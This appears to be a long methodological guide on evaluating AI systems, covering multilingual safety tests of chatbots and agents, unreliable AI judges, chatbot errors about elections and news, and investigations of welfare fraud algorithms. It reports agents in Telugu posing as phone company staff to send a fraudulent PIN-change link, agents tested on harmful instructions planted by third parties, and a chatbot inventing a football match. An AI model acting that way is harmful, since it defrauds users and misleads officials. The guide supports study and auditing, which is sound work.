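Indirect refusals are hard for an AI judge to detect. In Farsi, the judge detected a refusal only if it came at the start of the answer. In the Japanese results above, the annotators counted 376 refusals by the two models, and the judge detected 217 of them. An evaluator who relied on the judge would have greatly underestimated how often the models refused.

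### Agents that can act

A person who gets bad advice from a chatbot still has to act on it, whereas an agent can send the email or transfer the money itself. The institutes tested agents in their next exercise, described in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which was run in nine languages. The UK led a separate part on hacking ability.

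Two agents each attempted 156 tasks per language with simulated tools. In 93 tasks, the user asked for something harmful, and the agent passed if it refused. In 38, the user's request was harmless but the agent came across a harmful instruction from someone else, which it had to ignore or refuse while still helping the user. The last 25 were harmless but easy to handle badly, such as posting a file of messages when one contained a password. The agent passed these if it finished the task safely or asked for clarification.

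| Language | Agent A passed | Agent B passed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 57% | 24% |
| Japanese | 52% | 25% |
| French | 51% | 35% |
| Kiswahili | 51% | 20% |
| Hindi | 48% | 26% |
| Farsi | 47% | 21% |
| Korean | 40% | 20% |
| Mandarin | 39% | 27% |
| Telugu | 33% | 14% |

The Japanese and Mandarin figures combine the results those teams published for each kind of task, and the Telugu figures are the lowest rates Seah and colleagues report. With 156 tasks, a rate near 50% is uncertain by about 8 points either way, so the order in the middle of the table means little.

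The evidence of a gap is stronger for Korean because its team compared results on the same tasks in English and Korean. Of 239 pairs, the agents passed 50 only in English and 9 only in Korean. The method used earlier for Swahili gives a gap of about 17 percentage points (interval 11 to 23). The interval should probably be a little wider, because both agents did the same tasks.

A higher pass rate may reflect weaker language ability rather than better safeguards. Agent B handled leaks of sensitive information better in Farsi than in English, but the Canadian team suspected it was less able to follow harmful instructions in Farsi and expected its safety to worsen as its Farsi improved. In Telugu, by contrast, both agents posed as phone company staff and sent a customer a fake link for changing a mobile-money PIN, a task they had refused in English.

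The two exercises don't show that agents are about half as safe as chatbots, because the second used different models, risks and tasks, and a partly different set of languages. It also counted different things as failures. An agent could fail a harmless task because it couldn't use the tools, and about 30% of harmless tasks in English ended in execution failures. A chatbot that misunderstood a harmful question could be scored as safe. Seah and colleagues think the lower rates may still point to greater safety problems with agents. This is plausible, but testing it would require the same models and risks in both settings.

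### Right average, wrong verdicts

AI judges also did worse on agents. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the two judges disagreed with human annotators in about 23% and 28% of cases on average, usually by being too lenient. When an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, annotators failed it for starting, but some judges passed it because it hadn't finished. Disagreement may have risen partly because the organisers improved the procedure, this time keeping the judges' verdicts off the annotators' main sheet.

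The Japanese team's check of Agent A's English results shows that a judge can match the human total while misjudging particular kinds of task. The judge and the human annotators each passed 88 of the 156 tasks. But the judge passed 61 of the 93 harmful requests, while the annotators passed 46. On the 38 tasks with a harmful instruction from someone else, the judge passed 10 and the annotators passed 25. These errors cancelled out exactly, so an evaluator who compared only the totals would have trusted a judge that was too lenient on harmful requests and far too strict on harmful instructions from someone else.

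### Testing chatbots and filters for refugees

General safety tests can also miss what is dangerous for a particular group. Roya Pakzad, founder of the human rights research group Taraaz, tested chatbots on questions that refugees and asylum seekers ask. Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation* describes how eight of its linguists made 655 evaluations of answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small. They compared answers in English with answers in Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Sorani Kurdish.

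In one scenario, a person with chest pain, night sweats and weight loss couldn't see a doctor because they were undocumented. The chatbots listed herbal remedies in every test outside English. In English, Gemini sometimes refused to list them, warned that the symptoms were serious and advised medical care. It never refused in Arabic, Pashto or Kurdish. In another case, a chatbot answering in Farsi advised a political refugee to contact the Iranian embassy. This is routine advice for a tourist who has lost a passport, but it could expose a refugee to persecution.

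A Gemini-based judge graded the same answers. It never chose "unsure", although the linguists often did when rating fairness. The linguists flagged differences in tone and empathy in 241 cases, and the judge flagged them in 159. The judge sometimes credited an answer with a safety disclaimer it didn't contain. Gemini was also one of the chatbots under test, so the judge was partly grading answers from its own model family, which the Singapore exercise had avoided. Respond Crisis Translation provides human translators, so it has an interest in showing that people are needed. But outside researchers can check its conclusions, because the Mozilla Data Collective's *Multilingual Humanitarian Response Eval (MHRE)* contains both the human and the AI ratings.

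Many organisations put a filter between the chatbot and the user, often another language model that checks each answer against a written policy. In *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, Pakzad tested three such filters with software by Daniel Nissani of Mozilla.ai. Three chatbots answered 30 questions in English and the same 30 in Farsi. Each filter checked every answer twice, once against an English policy and once against a Farsi policy with the same meaning, so its verdict should have been the same both times.

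| Filter | What counted as a changed verdict | Changed verdicts per 60 answers, by chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Glider | A shift of 2 or more points on a five-point scale | 22 to 32 |
| GPT-5-nano | A switch between pass and fail | 6 to 13 |
| FlowJudge | A shift of 2 or more points on a five-point scale | 0 to 2 |

FlowJudge looks the most reliable, but it gave high scores to almost everything, and a filter that approves nearly every answer will be consistent in any language. It rated Mistral Small's Farsi answers at about 4.7 out of 5 on average, while Pakzad, who speaks Farsi and has worked with refugees, gave them 3.55. Pakzad was the only human rater, and FlowJudge and Glider were each run only once, so the exact figures need to be confirmed by repeat tests.

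The filters also assessed factual claims that they had no means of checking. In one question, an Iranian in Milan asked how many days he had to appeal against a rejected asylum claim. The chatbots gave deadlines of around 15 and 30 days, and their English and Farsi answers didn't always match. A filter still described an answer as accurate and fully compliant with the policy. An asylum seeker who believed the longer deadline when the shorter one applied could lose the right to appeal.

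## Checking what chatbots tell the public in different countries

Asylum appeal deadlines, polling hours, benefit rules and the name of the health minister differ between countries and change over time. A chatbot that gets all of these right for one country in May may be wrong by June, or wrong for a neighbouring country where people speak the same language. To test chatbots on this information, evaluators need an answer key that gives a place and a date for every entry.

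### Finding questions and fixing the answers

The questions should be ones people really ask, in the words they use. Some of the most detailed tests are about elections, and the testers found their questions in different ways. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a test for the American nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good that copied popular Google searches word for word. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) consulted current and former election officials for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*. Searches show what the public wants to know, though people may phrase things differently to a chatbot. Officials know which mistakes make people lose their vote, but they hear only from voters who contact them.

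Developers have the best records of what people ask chatbots. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) drew on 250,000 conversations from one week and found that people asked Claude whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US conversations. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported that people were much more likely to want help deciding in low-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures, which a test limited to famous races would miss.

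De la Fuente and her colleagues at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, wrote complete answers before grading any of the models' replies. They used official state and local websites, then checked news reports for lawsuits and new laws. The second step mattered in Arizona, where voters have a few days after the election to confirm a signature that officials couldn't verify. The limit used to be five business days, but for 2026 it was five calendar days. The election was on Tuesday 3 November, so voters had until Sunday 8 November, rather than Tuesday 10 November under the old rule. Five of the six models tested gave the old limit.

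Each entry in the key should therefore include the official source, the date the answer takes effect and a date to recheck it. Someone local, such as an election official or a news editor, should confirm the entry. Some keys also have to vary by address. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), The Washington Post asked six chatbots for guides to the races at addresses in every US county. The chatbots failed to name the congressional district 48% of the time.

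It helps to test the same fact with both a narrow question and a broad one, because a voter who has never heard of a rule can only ask the broad one. Utah asks postal voters for four digits from an identity document, but officials can check the signature instead if the digits are missing. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of 36 answers to broader questions about postal voting, only nine mentioned the digits, and four of those explained the signature check.

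### Developer interface or consumer product

Many testers use a developer interface, which lets a program send questions straight to a model. This is faster than typing hundreds of questions into an app, but the app may behave differently. According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), the company's consumer app, Claude.ai, adds instructions on political neutrality to every conversation and shows a banner linking to a nonpartisan information service when users ask about voting. Tests run through the developer interface might not include the instructions or the banner.

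This difference makes it harder to interpret the test Gardner describes. The test covered ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. In an October 2026 sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote stated a wrong or outdated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. ChatGPT made such errors in about a tenth of its answers on voting, Copilot in a quarter and Claude in a third.

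Gardner does not say whether the answers behind these rates came from the chatbots' consumer products or from developer interfaces. For Claude, the difference could change what the rate means for voters, because the web version might give the same wrong deadline as the developer interface but also show a banner that leads the voter to the correct one. The testers could check this by putting the same questions to both versions on the same day, publishing the paired answers and recording any banners.

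In mid-October, The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026) reported that Anthropic would connect Claude to a database of official voting information. Answers Claude gave at the start and end of October might therefore have come from different versions of the product. The Washington Post found significant errors in its test, even though OpenAI and Anthropic had formed partnerships to get reliable election information.

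For every answer, the evaluator should record:

- the date and time, and the exact product and model
- whether the account was free or paid, and whether it contained earlier conversations
- the location and language
- whether web search was on
- the full reply, with its links and a screenshot

De la Fuente and colleagues reached five of their six models through developer interfaces, with web search available. They had to question Meta's chatbot by hand, so they warn against comparing its results directly with the others. They also found that answers without citations, probably because the model hadn't searched the web, were complete only a third of the time. A tester who forgets to turn on search could easily blame the chatbot for incomplete answers caused by the test setup.

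An account with no history makes a test easier to repeat, but it may not represent the public. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on how answers differ between people. An evaluator can repeat some of the questions from accounts with a realistic history.

### What counts as a bad answer

Graders should work without knowing which product wrote an answer. This means removing names and logos and shuffling the answers, though the style may still give some products away. Graders also need separate marks for different faults, because each has a different remedy. A 2025 study of news answers by European and North American public broadcasters provides examples:

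- **Wrong:** Perplexity claimed that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, when the law neither bans nor expressly permits it.
- **Outdated:** a month after Portugal's parliamentary election in May 2025, Copilot answered a question about who had won with the results from 2024.
- **Incomplete:** ChatGPT stated that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events. Scientists had studied only 29 of them in detail, so the proportion was 25 out of 29.
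- **Badly sourced:** Gemini answered a serious question about Elon Musk with a joke from a satirical radio programme, and linked to an unrelated video.
- **One-sided:** Copilot presented the White House's explanation of how it set tariffs as fact, although several economists had rejected it.

A single failure rate hides these differences. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI tested four chatbots and that 90% of their answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Only about 36% contained a factual error. At least 54% therefore failed for some other reason, and readers who saw only the 90% figure might think that nine answers in ten were false.

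### News answers in 18 countries

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) was a joint study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. It involved 22 organisations in 18 countries, working in 14 languages. The organisations chose 30 questions that audiences had asked, such as "Who is the Pope?", and translated them where necessary. In May and June 2025, they put the questions to the free versions of four assistants. Their journalists graded 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and opinions wrongly attributed to the broadcaster.

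Overall, 45% of answers had at least one significant problem, which the BBC/EBU toolkit for developers defines as one that could materially mislead the user.

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Sourcing | Missing context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | about 10% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | about 10% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | about 10% |

All four assistants had significant problems with accuracy in 18% to 22% of answers, so Gemini's facts were about as reliable as the others'. Gemini had far more problems overall because of missing, vague or unsuitable sources, which Google could fix without improving the model's factual accuracy.

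The method may have made sourcing problems more common than they are in ordinary use. Each question included a request to use the broadcaster's own reports where possible, which few members of the public would make. This let journalists check how the assistants treated their work, but it also gave the assistants more chances to misattribute something. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result because they fear that chatbots will draw away their audiences.

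The share of answers with significant problems ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another. With about 120 answers per broadcaster, chance alone would not explain such a wide range. But the study was not designed to compare languages. Some journalists may have been stricter, and some broadcasters' websites may have been harder for the assistants to search. Whether an answer contained any direct link to a source is a more objective measure, and answers in English lacked one much less often.

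The American election study allows a firmer comparison between languages because De la Fuente and colleagues asked the same questions about the same ten states in English and Spanish and graded the answers against one key. They found that 71% of English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of Spanish ones. Most of the difference came from Spanish answers that were broadly right but left out something a voter needed, such as a deadline. When asked whether a person could vote by mail, the models gave complete answers 77% of the time in English and 42% in Spanish.

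The researchers reviewed the 25 cases with the largest differences to check that they had graded both languages by the same standard. This can reveal a gap that the graders exaggerated, but not one they missed, so a random sample would have been a better check.

### Repeating the test

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, and its own results improved between the two rounds. The share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% (of 362) to 37% (of 237), a drop too large to be explained by chance. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could be chance. The comparison is rough because the questions changed and the BBC switched from paid to free versions of some assistants.

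The correct answers can also change between rounds. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot also gave the date of his death. An evaluator who reused an answer key from March would have marked all three correct. Someone should recheck every entry in the answer key before each round. When a rule changes between rounds, the evaluator should report that question separately to show how quickly the chatbots' answers reflect the change.

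In 2025, the EBU said it was looking for ways to continue its research on a rolling basis. Chara Podimata of MIT, who helped study 16 million chatbot answers about elections, told Fortune (2025) that researchers should run such studies at every election. Monthly rounds of testing would suit most public information, with extra rounds just before a vote or after a change in the law.

### How much 60 answers can show

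Suppose a newspaper in the clinic's town asks a chatbot 60 questions about local services and finds 6 errors. The error rate is 10%, but with so few answers the 95% interval runs from about 5% to 20%. A second chatbot makes 10 errors on the same questions, a rate of 17% with an interval from about 9% to 28%. These results don't give the newspaper good grounds to recommend the first chatbot. Treated as separate samples, they are consistent with its error rate being anywhere from 19 points lower than the second's to 5 points higher.

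To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size, the newspaper would need about 400 questions for each chatbot, or somewhat fewer if it analysed the answers in pairs. Sixty questions each would be enough to clearly distinguish an error rate of one in three from one in ten, but not from one in four.

The English results from de la Fuente and colleagues, based on 150 answers per model, show the same pattern. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%, which is too close to rank them with confidence. Both were well ahead of the other four, which scored between 61% and 66%. The uncertainty is probably greater than 150 answers would suggest, because the researchers asked seven of the 15 questions in every state, so a single weakness could count against a model ten times. They also asked each question only once per state.

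Even a precise error rate doesn't show whether people should avoid a chatbot. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it matters what voters would do instead, since few will spend hours researching at a county office. The newspaper could have a group of residents answer the same 60 questions using an ordinary web search, then grade their answers against the same key.

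### Who decides the right answer

Evaluators should separate practical rules from disputed claims and choose different people to settle each. An election office can say when the polls close, but it shouldn't be the only judge of whether it counted the votes honestly. For a disputed claim, the answer key should give the exact wording and the evidence, and people from rival parties should review both before the test. If they still disagree, the evaluator should publish their objections.

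De la Fuente and colleagues also asked leading questions based on false or misleading claims. The models rejected the claims in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones. Five of the six models failed to reject a claim about "ballot harvesting", the collection of other people's ballots, in North Carolina. But the state ordered a new congressional election in 2019 because of postal ballot fraud, so a cautious answer may be more accurate than a flat denial, depending on the exact wording of the question.

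The choice of questions can be one-sided even if the answer key is entirely correct. The test Gardner describes included common attacks on Democratic candidates in ten close races. This shows which sources chatbots use when someone repeats an attack. To find out whether chatbots treat the parties equally, the testers would also need to include comparable attacks on Republicans.

An answer key can't list a correct party for people who ask whom to vote for, but an evaluator can still test the chatbot's advice. The evaluator describes an imaginary voter who agrees with everything in one party's programme, asks the chatbot which party fits best, and repeats this for every party. If the chatbot keeps naming a larger party for voters who match a small one, its advice is poor, whatever one thinks of either party.

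Where the state controls information, a government website may still be the best source on how to renew an identity card but a poor source on how many people died at a protest. For questions like the death toll, evaluators can compare court and hospital records with reports from independent journalists, including those in exile, and outside observers. They may have to keep local contributors' names secret. The answer key should list the government's account separately from the best-supported answer, so that graders can accept a reply that attributes a figure to the government and reject one that presents it as fact.

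Sometimes the evidence won't settle a question, and the right answer is that nobody outside the government knows. Foreign researchers can be biased too, so the evaluator should publish the disputed entries and rescore the test without them. If the chatbots' ranking changes, readers should see both rankings.

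## Finding out how institutions use AI and getting access to test it

Before testing an AI system that an institution runs internally, an evaluator has to find out that the institution uses it, what staff do with the results, and how much of it outsiders may examine. Nobody outside a welfare office, for example, can enter a person's details into its fraud model and read the score, whereas anyone can ask a public chatbot when the polls close. The people the model scores may not know it exists.

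### What counts as misuse

An accusation of misuse is hard to test unless it includes a claim that a record or witness could confirm. The five kinds of accusation below are specific enough to test.

| Kind of misuse | Question to answer | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| No legal basis | Which law allows the institution to use these data in this way? | Statutes, impact assessments |
| Reuse for another purpose | Why did someone first collect the data or buy the tool? | Contracts, data-sharing agreements |
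| Use outside tested conditions | On which people, and in which languages, did anyone test this version? | Test reports, version records |
| No real human review or appeal | How often do staff overrule the system, and what happens when they do? | Case logs, appeal decisions, interviews |
| Surveillance of people who cannot object | Can people refuse without losing something they need? | Application forms, privacy notices |

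An accurate system can fail on any of these. Suppose the clinic gave its chatbot's records to the immigration authorities, who used a model to identify patients without residence papers. However accurate the model was, the authorities would be reusing conversations that people had started to get help with a fever, and greater accuracy would expose more of the patients without papers.

Misuse can also be unintentional. A caseworker with forty files to clear by Friday may accept whatever the system suggests. *Vurderingsstyrelsens automatiske robotløsning førte til fejl* (2025), an opinion by Denmark's parliamentary ombudsman (Folketingets Ombudsmand), concerns an automated step in property valuation that led to errors. The ombudsman noted that an authority that automates a step depends directly on having enough data of good enough quality.

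Institutions often say that a human reviews every decision, so evaluators need to ask what the review involves. In a case published by Københavns Kommune (2026), Copenhagen's citizen adviser, who oversees how the city treats its residents, asked the administration about automated decisions. The adviser's questions included whether the city always heard from the person concerned before deciding, including when it sent a decision that no human had read.

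### The order of an investigation

Public registers of AI systems are the obvious place to start, but many are incomplete and some countries have none. *Når algoritmer sagsbehandler* (2021), by Denmark's national human rights institution, Institut for Menneskerettigheder, reported that nobody had an overall picture of which Danish authorities used AI. Procurement records can fill some of the gaps. An institution has to describe what it wants to buy, and suppliers like to advertise what they have sold, so tenders, contracts and company websites may reveal a system's purpose, price and data sources.

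The evaluator can then send information requests, listing every item separately so that the institution can't use one sensitive item as a reason to withhold the rest. The list should include the legal basis, any impact assessment, the input variables, the code, the trained model and all test reports. The evaluator should also ask how many people the system flagged each year, and how many of them the institution investigated and penalised, broken down by group.

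Requests for information take time and often fail. Lighthouse Reports (2023), a European investigative newsroom, says it made more than 100 across a dozen countries and had to pay for some in Ireland. Refusals can be worth appealing. Denmark's parliamentary ombudsman, Folketingets Ombudsmand, found in *Myndigheder kan ikke generelt undlade at ekstrahere forkerte oplysninger* (2025) that authorities can't generally withhold facts behind a decision on the grounds that those facts were wrong or out of date. The ombudsman also criticised how the national welfare agency handled a request and asked it to reopen the case.

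Requests also help to check whether an institution has really stopped using a system. Dutch authorities phased out a fraud scorecard nationally in 2020, but Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* describes documents showing that several municipalities kept using other software with the same scoring algorithm.

Interviews provide information missing from the documents. Staff can describe the last case they handled, how long it took and whether they needed a manager's permission to disagree with the system. People affected can provide their letters, which show when the institution acted and what reasons it gave. The evaluator should interview both groups, since a manual may describe an appeal process that nobody has managed to use.

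With this evidence, the evaluator can map the steps that lead to a consequence and record the number of people at each one. The steps are typically the data, the score, the list of suspects, the investigation, the decision and the appeal. Technical tests come last because their design depends on the map. For example, if an office investigates only the 1,000 people with the highest scores, the evaluator needs to know who they are, because comparing average scores could miss the groups that suffer most.

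### What each level of access allows

| Access | What an evaluator can conclude | What usually remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only, such as letters and refusals | That the institution treated particular people wrongly | The cause and, without a representative sample, the error rate |
| Documents | What the designers intended, which data they chose and what tests they reported | How the system scores people in practice |
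| Code | How the developers built and processed the model | What the model learned from its training data |
| The trained model | How a change in one characteristic changes a score | How often the model is wrong about real people |
| Individual records with outcomes | How often the system wrongly flags people in each group | Whether the recorded outcomes are themselves correct |

Each level of access is most useful when the evaluator also has the levels above it. For example, a file of individual records is hard to interpret without documents that explain the columns. Evaluators can sometimes learn more about harm from outputs than from code, particularly if a court orders officials to recheck thousands of cases.

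Documents can be enough to raise concerns about a system before an institution starts using it. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) argues that anyone could have identified the bias in Rotterdam's fraud model in advance by studying its categories against the history of Dutch welfare. But a list of inputs doesn't show how much each one affects the result. A worrying variable may have no effect, or several harmless-looking ones may together predict someone's ethnicity well.

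### Denmark: redacted documents

Denmark's welfare agency, Udbetaling Danmark (UDK), pays pensions, child benefits and other support to about 2.4 million people. In 2019 it reportedly had about 60 models for choosing whom to check for fraud or error. Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) is based on 34 interviews, two focus groups, and information requests to national and local authorities. UDK provided redacted documents on four models. It refused to share code or data, or to take part in a joint audit, because it considered the data sensitive and feared that details of the models would help fraudsters.

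The documents still revealed some questionable choices. One model, "Model Abroad", measures how strong a person's ties are to other countries, and UDK used it to prioritise people with stronger ties outside the European Economic Area. Another, "Really Single", looks for unusual households among people who receive extra money for being single. Its housing and residence inputs appear to carry a lot of weight, according to GIJN's *How We Did It*, so it may pick out families with several generations living together. A model for maternity benefits was trained on only about 30 known cases of fraud.

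Amnesty International concluded that using foreign ties discriminates directly by nationality. The documents support the narrower point that UDK treated those ties as a reason for closer checks. They don't show how many more foreign citizens the models selected, or how many of those people had done nothing wrong. UDK said it didn't hold the demographic data needed to find out and that it overwrote its lists of high-risk cases. Yet its officials said they made sure the models caught a similar share of real cases in different demographic groups. It is hard to see how they could check this without demographic data.

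Fifteen days after the report came out, the board of Udbetaling Danmark (2024) said in a statement to the employment minister that much of the criticism was factually wrong. It said that the law authorised the checks, that the unit running them used no sensitive data or generative AI, and that employees investigated every case before deciding whether to stop or reduce a benefit. The unit does use citizenship data, which Danish law doesn't class as sensitive. Having employees investigate each case answers only part of the criticism, because the models help determine who is investigated.

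The statement also gives figures for UDK's check for pensioners who wrongly took their pensions abroad. UDK automatically excluded 98% of pensioners and ranked the rest. In 2023 it opened 351 investigations, and the check led to 36 decisions worth 9.2 million kroner, or about one decision for every ten investigations. Some cases may have carried over between years, but most of the people investigated probably had no decision made against them. A breakdown of the investigations and decisions by citizenship would help considerably to test Amnesty International's claim.

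The statement didn't offer the pause that Amnesty International had asked for. By October 2026, the Danish government was proposing a law to allow wider use of AI in public casework. Henrik Palmer Olsen, a law professor at the University of Copenhagen, thought the bill lacked an important detail, according to Computerworld's *Professor* (2026). In Computerworld's *AI buldrer ind i den kommunale sagsbehandling* (2026), the deputy head of the social workers' union also warned about the change.

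### Rotterdam: code and a trained model

Rotterdam disclosed much more to outsiders. From 2017 to 2021, the city used a model built with the consulting firm Accenture to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their supposed risk of fraud. Each year it investigated about 1,000 of those with the highest scores. Some investigations involved only document checks, but others included home visits, where officers reportedly counted toothbrushes.

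*Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes how Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years getting access to a city's model. The city first released the code, the list of 315 inputs and its own evaluations, and later the trained model. It refused to release the training data for privacy reasons and sent charts of each variable instead. But the city had accidentally left real rows of data, without names or postcodes, in the file behind the charts.

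The journalists could now test the effect of one characteristic at a time. For gender, they made two copies of the data, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and compared the scores. Across their tests, the model scored women, young people, parents and people short of money more harshly. Some inputs about language also raised the scores of people who spoke poor Dutch. In its own evaluation, the city found that the model was only 50% better at finding fraud than random selection. For example, if checking 100 random households found fraud in 10, checking 100 chosen by the model would find it in 15.

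The tests couldn't show whether the model was wrong more often about women, because Rotterdam didn't provide investigation results broken down by group. The training data also came from people the city had already investigated, who weren't typical of everyone on welfare.

The code contained a script to check whether the model selected too many people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status. When the journalists asked, Rotterdam confirmed that nobody had used it. An evaluator who had only the code might have assumed that the city ran this check.

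Rotterdam's director of income, Annemarie de Rotte, said the city had disclosed the model to be transparent and to learn from others. The city had already stopped using the model in 2021. Government-backed auditors had found that people couldn't tell whether the model had flagged them and that some of its data risked producing biased results, according to an article published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. Van Schie and colleagues write that the city discontinued the model in 2023 after the journalists' report, although their table lists it as in use from 2018 to 2021. The investigation may have helped to make the 2021 pause permanent, but it can't have caused it.

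### Telangana: refusals and a court-ordered recheck

In the Indian state of Telangana, poor families need a food security card to buy subsidised rice. To check whether they qualify, the state uses a system called Samagra Vedika, which searches up to 30 government databases for records that seem to belong to the same person. Because officials spell names and addresses differently, the system has to accept approximate matches. A stricter matching rule confuses fewer people with similar names but misses more real matches.

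Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024) reports that the state first had the system built for the Hyderabad police, to profile people of interest, and began using it for food cards the same year, 2016. The state refused to release the code or data formats because the supplier, Posidex, had rights over them, and Posidex refused an interview. The reporters instead used bidding records, court papers and more than a dozen interviews.

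One of the people they met was Bismillah Bee, a widow who peels garlic for a living. The system had confused her husband Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali. She traced the car's real owner with help from a charity. Officials admitted the mistake but then refused her a card, wrongly claiming that her family's income was too high. Staff could overrule the system only if they supplied reasons and evidence, so accepting its result was always less work.

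A few such stories can't show how common the errors were. In April 2022, after the campaigner S. Q. Masood brought a case, India's Supreme Court told the state to carry out field checks on all the cancelled cards and deal with complaints quickly, according to Deccan Herald's *Supreme Court questions Telangana over cancelling 21 lakh ration cards*. By July, the state had processed 205,734 of 491,899 recheck applications and approved 15,471 of those, or 7.5%.

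State officials approved more than 15,000 applications from people the state had excluded, which is strong evidence of a serious problem. If they approved the remaining applications at the same rate, the total would be about 37,000. The Pulitzer Center article goes too far in concluding that at least 7.5% of the cards were wrongly rejected, because the people who applied were not a random sample of the roughly 1.9 million families who had lost their cards. Families with a strong case were perhaps more likely to apply, while others may have moved away or given up. Some applicants may also have become eligible only after losing their cards.

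The state had said it linked a vehicle or house to the wrong person in less than 5% of cases. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 7.5%, which concerns cancelled cards rather than links between records. Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in the state's IT department, said the old system of home visits had depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption, and that departments had found Samagra Vedika very accurate. Neither the state nor Posidex has published data that would let outsiders check. In January 2024, the state was using the same technology to issue new cards, according to South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024), and Bee was still waiting for hers.

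### A chatbot's mistake in a police report

Generative AI is harder to trace because staff can use it without their institution buying a special system. In October 2025, a safety group in Birmingham, England, barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match against Aston Villa, relying partly on intelligence from West Midlands Police. The intelligence mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. Craig Guildford, then the chief constable, first told a parliamentary committee that the force did not use AI. In January 2026, he wrote to the committee that the false match had come from Microsoft Copilot, and he retired that month. Inspectors found several other errors in the intelligence, so the invented match alone doesn't explain the ban.

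In this case, outsiders had only the output and the chief constable's explanation. A search for contracts to buy "AI systems" could easily have missed Copilot, which many organisations get with their office software. Investigators should ask which general-purpose assistants staff can use and what rules apply, and request the prompts and drafts behind a particular document. Even without access to the AI, they can compare each factual claim in an official report with its source.

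### Running tests without seeing the records

Privacy law can prevent an agency from handing over the individual records that an evaluator most needs. With remote access, the evaluator can instead write the test code and try it on invented records with the same columns as the real ones. The agency then runs the code on its own computers and returns only totals, such as how many Dutch and foreign applicants the system wrongly flagged.

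Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how journalists tested a welfare fraud model that Amsterdam had tried to make fair and later abandoned. The city readily shared its model and documents, but European data protection law barred it from sharing records of how it had scored real applicants. City officials instead ran the journalists' tests themselves and returned totals by gender, age, citizenship and parenthood, which revealed biases in the live pilot.

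Totals protect privacy only if the groups are large enough. If the agency reports that it wrongly flagged one single father in a small district, his neighbours may know who he is. Two large totals can cause the same problem if the groups differ by only one person, because subtracting one total from the other reveals that person's result. The agency and the evaluator should agree on a minimum group size and check the full set of tables before the agency releases any of them.

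The evaluator also has to trust the agency to run the right code on the right records. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* acknowledges that the city could have supplied incorrect or invented numbers. The journalists saw no sign of this, and the totals largely agreed with the city's internal reports. But when officials reran parts of their own analysis, they couldn't fully reproduce the earlier results, so even an honest agency may return the wrong figures.

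Some precautions reduce how much the evaluator has to trust the agency. The agency can save a fixed copy of the data and model before it sees the tests, and an independent auditor can watch the run. The evaluator can also ask for simple totals that should match published figures, such as the number of applicants in a given year. None of this helps if the agency deletes the records, as UDK said it did with its high-risk lists.

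### Protecting sources and investigators

People who depend on an institution take a risk when they help someone investigate it. Amnesty International struggled to find Danes who would talk about being investigated for fraud, because many feared retaliation by the authorities. It recruited people through organisations they already knew and changed some participants' names. In other countries, sources might face dismissal, prosecution or deportation, and investigators might face lawsuits, surveillance or the seizure of their laptops.

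Changing a participant's name may not hide her identity from a welfare agency, which can look up her age, city and country of birth in its registers. Newspaper readers are unlikely to recognise her from the same details. If only one participant comes from a particular country, the evaluator should consider leaving the country out. Before publication, the evaluator should show participants exactly what the text reveals about them and give them a chance to withdraw.

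Investigators should keep names apart from interview notes, limit who can open either file, and avoid contacting officials through their work accounts. Leaked or accidentally released data need the same care. After finding the rows Rotterdam had disclosed, the journalists moved them to a secure place, restricted access, and consulted privacy experts and media lawyers. They decided to keep the data for the analysis and delete them after publication.

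An information request can expose the person who sends it, because it usually includes their name and reveals what they suspect. Where that is dangerous, a lawyer or a foreign partner may be able to file it instead. Evaluators should get legal advice before testing a welfare system with invented applicants, because a false benefit claim may be a crime, and a hostile government could use it to prosecute them.

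## Measuring unfair treatment by a decision system

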